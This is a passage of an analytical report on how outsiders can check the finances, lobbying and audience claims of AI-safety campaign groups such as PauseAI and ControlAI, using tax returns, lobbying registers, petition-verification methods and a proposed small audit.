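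Even Wouters and Walgrave's small protest had 500 people, about as many as the largest AI safety marches. Their results suggest that growing from 500 to 5,000 would impress politicians, but they did not test growth from 60 to 300. The reports also stated whether turnout was above or below expectations, so some of the effect may come from surprise. A group that predicts 200 marchers and gets 400 might therefore do better than one that predicts 1,000 and gets 600.

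Protest size mattered less in a later experiment. *Experimental Evidence from Belgium on Local Politicians’ Engagement with Protests* covers 1,003 local politicians, who read about protests that varied in size, peacefulness and how easily politicians could act on the demand. The politicians were most responsive to peaceful protests, while large protests mainly influenced what a party put on its agenda. Local politicians have little power over asylum or AI, and may judge protests by whether they can act on the demands. Both experiments measured what politicians said they would do, and they might not follow through.

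### Organising over years

Experiments have also tested the slower work that PauseAI describes as its strength, though in local campaigns about alcohol. In the 1990s Alexander Wagenaar and colleagues ran a trial in 15 communities in Minnesota and Wisconsin, placing an organiser in some of them to campaign against alcohol sales to young people. According to 50CAN, over two and a half years the organisers held 1,518 one-to-one meetings and recruited 2,415 residents, of whom 141 met every month to lead the work. In the communities with organisers, police, shops and event organisers changed their practices, and bars and restaurants became less likely to serve young people. In a later trial in the Cherokee Nation in Oklahoma, sales to young-looking buyers fell by 18 percentage points.

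About 6% of the recruits became regular leaders, each after more than ten meetings on average. This is slower than building a mailing list, but it changed what institutions did, an outcome that hardly any study of emails or marches has measured. The organisers also had an advantage that PauseAI lacks, because their targets were a few dozen local shops and police departments run by people who might meet the campaigners in the street. A volunteer team in one constituency can build that kind of relationship with its MP, but not with OpenAI or the White House.

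## What an outsider can check: accounts, registers and audits

Official records show the finances of some campaign groups and a little of their lobbying, but almost nothing about their audiences. The fullest record is PauseAI US's 2024 tax return, which lists income of $288,319 and three employees. None of the four groups appears to have published an independent audit of its subscribers, volunteers or messages. But petition authorities have checked signatures for decades, and a group with a few staff could afford a modest check of its own numbers.

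The website Siviq republishes American nonprofits' tax returns, including one from PauseAI US. ControlAI has an entry in the lobby register of Germany's parliament, the Bundestag (2026). PauseAI's *Legal Information* page, which Dutch charity rules require, describes the group's finances only in outline.

| Group | Record | Period | Income | Staff | Lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI US | US tax return | 2024 | $288,319 | 3 employees | $21,752 |
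| ControlAI | German lobby register | February to December 2025 | €110,001–120,000 in donations | 0.00 full-time lobbying posts | €0 |
| PauseAI | Dutch foundation's accounts | February 2024 to December 2025 | report due by end of June 2026 | – | – |
| StopAI | no known accounts | – | – | – | – |

StopAI may not have to file a detailed return. An American nonprofit that normally takes in $50,000 or less a year has to file only an electronic postcard, which contains no accounts.

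### PauseAI US's tax return

American nonprofits with an income of $200,000 or more file a public Form 990 each year. PauseAI US spent $249,095 in 2024, its first year, and 83% of that went on pay and benefits. It divides its programme spending into education ($68,453), volunteers and community ($55,625) and lobbying ($21,752). The lobbying total covers an employee who met lawmakers in Washington and workshops that taught supporters to contact their own lawmakers. PauseAI US spent $1,105 on advertising, so adverts can hardly have brought in much of its audience that year.

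An outsider can check part of PauseAI US's income against a funder's filing. Grantable's *Pauseai Us*, which compiles grants from funders' filings, shows $100,000 from Manifold for Charity, the nonprofit behind the funding platform Manifund. This is just over a third of PauseAI US's income. The grant was for work up to mid-2025, so if PauseAI US booked it in 2024, that year's income includes money meant for 2025. Without the grant, the group would have spent about $61,000 more than it received.

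No outside accountant audited or reviewed the accounts. The tax return lists $62,823 of spending as grants in its programme descriptions but zero grants paid in its summary, which is probably a form-filling mistake. Tax returns are self-reported, although an officer has to sign them under penalty of perjury.

PauseAI US also answered "no" when the form asked whether it had local chapters, branches or affiliates. Its claim to have founded over 50 local groups can still be true, because informal volunteer groups may not count as branches and many may have started after 2024.

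The only participation figure on Form 990 is the number of volunteers, which organisations may reasonably estimate if they keep no record. The form has no line for messages or meetings. On its donation page, *PauseAI US*, the group reports 194 meetings with lawmakers and more than 5,000 calls and emails. Its Form 990 shows that it paid someone who could have held such meetings, but not how many took place.

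### PauseAI's $600,000

Da Rui and Fournes write that PauseAI has operated on less than $600,000 since 2023, or under $200,000 a year. No public filing can yet confirm this. PauseAI set up its Dutch foundation in February 2024, and its first financial year ran until the end of 2025. PauseAI promised an annual report within six months of the end of that year but does not appear to have published one. The report will cover about 22 months of the roughly three years in the claim, leaving out 2023, before the foundation existed, and the first half of 2026.

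The claim may also cover more organisations than the foundation's accounts will. PauseAI France has its own payroll, and da Rui and Fournes count its campaigns among PauseAI's achievements on that budget. They don't say whether the $600,000 includes money the French chapter raised itself. If the foundation gave grants to chapters, adding their accounts to the foundation's would count that money twice.

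The $600,000 total is plausible for an organisation that long relied on volunteers and a couple of contractors. PauseAI US spent more in 2024 than PauseAI spent in an average year. But the total understates the work that went into PauseAI. Fournes, for example, worked for it full-time for two years without pay. Paying Fournes PauseAI US's average wage of about $62,000 a year would have added $124,000, about a fifth of the total.

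In mid-2026, da Rui and Fournes wrote that PauseAI's money would last until October. They estimated that it needed $300,000 a year to survive, about $1 million for their growth plan, and $3.5 million for a larger plan. PauseAI was still holding marches in November and December, so it presumably found some money, and its 2026 accounts should show how much.

Larger Dutch charities fill in a standard form that would show how PauseAI divides its spending. The *2025 Stichting CFG ANBI form*, from another Dutch foundation, the Centre for Future Generations, has separate lines for public information, research, education, and lobbying and advocacy. Charities must also describe their activities, and PauseAI reports in its description that its Discord server averages 100 messages a day. With 2,000 members, that would be one message per member every 20 days, though a few people may write most of them.

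### ControlAI's companies and the lobbying registers

ControlAI's *Privacy Policy* gives its registered name as Secure Future Research Ltd, so anyone who searches the British company register for "ControlAI" may miss its accounts. British law exempts most small companies from an audit. For financial years starting since April 2025, a company generally counts as small if it meets two of three limits: turnover of up to £15 million, assets of up to £7.5 million and an average of up to 50 employees. With fewer than fifteen staff, ControlAI almost certainly qualifies as small.

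A small company can also leave its income and spending out of the public copy of its accounts. The copy must still give the average number of employees and what the company owned and owed at the end of the year. An outsider could therefore check ControlAI's staff numbers without learning its budget.

PauseAI has said that ControlAI's budget is about ten times its own. If PauseAI meant its own average since 2023, ControlAI's budget would be up to $2 million a year. *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, by Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, estimates that ControlAI would need $50 million a year for "a concrete chance" of achieving an international ban within a few years. This is a fundraising goal, about 25 times the rough estimate of ControlAI's present budget.

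ControlAI's German register entry gives a Washington address and shows one large donor, Secure Future Research. The British company therefore seems to have funded its American counterpart, so adding the two organisations' incomes would count the same money twice. The entry's zeros for lobbying cover February to December 2025, before ControlAI joined the register in January 2026, so they don't reflect its work in Germany since then.

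American lobbyists report their spending every quarter, rounded to the nearest $10,000, along with the issues and bills they worked on. Control AI US, Inc. has registered as a lobbying organisation. The reports list the chambers of Congress that lobbyists contacted but not individual members, so they can't confirm ControlAI's count of briefings. They also generally leave out the cost of asking the public to write to lawmakers. They are more useful for checking what a group lobbied about. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Control AI* covers an earlier campaign and mentions three bills from the 2023–24 Congress, all about deepfakes and other AI imitations of people. ControlAI's early lobbying in Washington should therefore not be counted as work for a ban on superintelligence.

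Britain's register is narrower still, covering only consultants who contact ministers or the most senior civil servants on behalf of a client. ControlAI's own staff can therefore brief MPs without appearing in it. The figure of more than 160 briefings comes from ControlAI and from an assessment whose writers have ties to the group. Scotland requires paid lobbyists to record face-to-face conversations with members of its parliament, but exempts most organisations with fewer than ten full-time staff.

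The European Union's register lists a campaign group's yearly budget and main sources of funding. Members of the European Parliament must publish their meetings with lobbyists, which gives outsiders a better check because the politician keeps the record rather than the group. A reader could compare these records with any number of meetings that PauseAI or ControlAI announced for Brussels.

### Why a financial audit leaves out the audience

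A financial auditor gives an opinion on whether an organisation's accounts fairly present its finances. The auditor may ask the bank to confirm a balance, match a sample of payments to invoices and trace large donations to their donors. The opinion does not cover the number of newsletter subscribers, because that number is not in the accounts. If the annual report mentions subscribers, the auditor checks whether that passage conflicts with the accounts but does not test the number.

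The Future of Life Institute's *2025 Audited Financial Statements* show contributions of $45.2 million. The auditor's opinion covers that figure but not the number of people who used the institute's tool for writing to legislators.

Fee income can be used to check membership numbers. If PauseAI France charged everyone the same fee, an auditor could divide its fee income by the fee and compare the result with its count of a hundred-odd paying members. The same check isn't possible for PauseAI US in 2024, because it reported no membership dues that year.

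Searches found no outside audit of the groups' audiences. They covered the groups' websites, PauseAI US's tax return, the lobbying registers and the funding appeals, including the unverified November 2026 roundup. Accountants could carry out such an audit. US advertisers and publishers founded the Audit Bureau of Circulations in 1914 because advertisers paid according to a newspaper's circulation and did not trust publishers to count it. Donors to AI campaigns have not yet demanded anything similar.

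### How petitions check signatures

To sign a petition on the UK Parliament's website, people must give a name, an email address and a postcode, then click a link in an email before their signature counts. Staff also look for suspicious patterns. In 2016 they removed about 77,000 signatures from a petition for a second referendum on the European Union, after tens of thousands of signers claimed to live in Vatican City. The website doesn't check names against the electoral roll, so someone with several email addresses could still sign more than once.

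A British campaign could use Parliament's petitions website for free. The government responds to petitions with 10,000 signatures, and Parliament considers those with 100,000 for debate. If one in five of ControlAI's roughly 50,000 British subscribers signed a petition, that would be enough for a response, and the website would publish the number of signatures from each constituency.

A European Citizens' Initiative, which asks the European Commission to propose a law, has stricter checks. It needs a million valid signatures, including a minimum number from each of at least seven countries. Signers give details such as a date of birth or an identity number, depending on the country. National authorities verify the signatures, often by checking a random sample.

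American states that let citizens propose laws check petition signatures against their lists of registered voters. In California, officials usually begin with a random sample of 3% of the signatures, or 500 if that is more, and use it to estimate how many are valid. The petition qualifies if the estimate is above 110% of the number required and fails if it is below 95%. Otherwise, officials check every signature.

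Duplicates need special treatment, because a sample usually catches only one signature of a pair. The chance of drawing both is:

0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009, or about 1 in 1,100

Each duplicate pair in the sample therefore suggests about 1,100 pairs in the whole petition. A campaign group should search its full list for duplicates, which a computer can do in seconds.

### Eighteen million fake comments

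In May 2021 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, published the results of an investigation into public comments on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. The American telecoms regulator had received more than 22 million comments in 2017 on its plan to repeal the rules, and the investigation found that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

A campaign funded by broadband companies paid $4.2 million for more than 8.5 million of the comments, about 50 cents each. The firms it hired were supposed to recruit real people with rewards such as gift cards and sweepstake entries, but nearly all of them faked the consent and attached real people's names and addresses to comments those people had never seen. The same campaign sent over half a million fake letters to Congress. On the other side, a 19-year-old student used software to submit more than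 7.7 million comments under invented names.

Checking names against addresses would not have exposed the fake broadband comments, because both were often real. Somebody had to ask the people named whether the comments were theirs. The investigators also found no evidence that the broadband companies had known directly about the fraud. An organisation that relies on a contractor's records can therefore publish a false total in good faith.

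Nothing suggests that the AI groups' messages are fake, but the risk would increase if a group paid a firm for each signature.

### An audit that a small group could afford

Suppose a group with 200,000 subscribers hires an independent auditor. The group first defines "subscriber" and "volunteer" in writing, then saves a copy of its list on an agreed date so that nobody can alter it after the auditor arrives.

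The auditor's script puts every email address into a standard form and uses a secret key to hash it into a code. The same method could measure the overlap between two groups' lists. Counting the distinct codes removes repeated addresses but still double-counts people who signed up with two addresses. A sample would be almost useless for finding repeats. Even if 10,000 people were on the list twice, a random sample of 400 entries would have only about a 4% chance of containing both entries for even one of them.

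A sample works well for estimating how many addresses still function. The margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(share × (1 − share) ÷ sample size)

For a random sample of 400 addresses from a mailing list, the margin of error is at most about five percentage points. The auditor emails these people to ask whether they remember subscribing and still want the messages. At the typical nonprofit's click rate of 2.3%, one email to 400 people would bring about nine clicks, so the auditor would need to send personal reminders. Suppose that 12 messages bounce, 100 people confirm and 288 don't reply. At least a quarter of the sample are real subscribers and at least 3% of the addresses are dead, but the 288 silent addresses could belong to uninterested people or be abandoned. The auditor should publish all three numbers.

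To check messages to lawmakers, the auditor picks ten legislative offices and asks each how many messages it received on the subject in a given fortnight. The auditor then compares the answers with the campaign tool's log. Some offices will refuse or have no record, and spam filters will cause some differences. As a second check, the auditor asks 50 of the senders whether they wrote and whether they got a reply.

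To check volunteer numbers, the auditor makes a retention table of everyone who applied in one month, including those nobody called back, and then asks 40 of them, chosen at random, whether the records are right. PauseAI could start with its roughly 200 monthly applicants, since it already manages its volunteers in Airtable, an online database.

The hours below are rough estimates for the whole audit.

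| Task | Auditor's hours | Group's hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing definitions and saving the list | 8 | 8 |
| Removing duplicates | 6 | 4 |
| Contacting 400 subscribers | 24 | 4 |
| Checking messages with offices and senders | 20 | 8 |
| Following a month's volunteers | 16 | 16 |
| Writing the report | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 80 | 40 |

At $100 an hour, the auditor would cost $8,000, which is about 3% of what PauseAI US spent in 2024 and less than half of its $19,138 accounting bill. The 40 hours of staff time may be harder to find for a group with three employees. ControlAI could afford the full audit. PauseAI and PauseAI US would do better to start by auditing their volunteer numbers. That would take two days of staff time, cost $1,600, and settle what is least clear from their current figures.

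#### Privacy

A list of people who support a political cause is sensitive. British and European law gives extra protection to "special category" data, which includes political opinions, and ControlAI says in its privacy policy that it collects such data. Hashed addresses usually still count as personal data, because whoever holds the key can test whether someone is on the list. The safest arrangement is for the auditor to run the script on the group's computer, take away only the names in the samples and delete them afterwards. The group should also tell subscribers in its privacy notice that an auditor may contact them.

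StopAI has a stronger reason to keep its list private, since some of its members risk arrest and a court could order an auditor to hand over records. In 1958 the US Supreme Court ruled that Alabama could not force the civil rights organisation NAACP to reveal its members' names, because some members had lost their jobs and been threatened with violence after being exposed. For StopAI, it would be enough for an outsider to count defendants in public court records.

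The first group to publish an audited figure would probably look smaller than rivals that still published raw totals. Funders could remove that disadvantage by requiring the same audit of every applicant and paying for it. They should also have each group agree to publish the result before anyone knows what it is.
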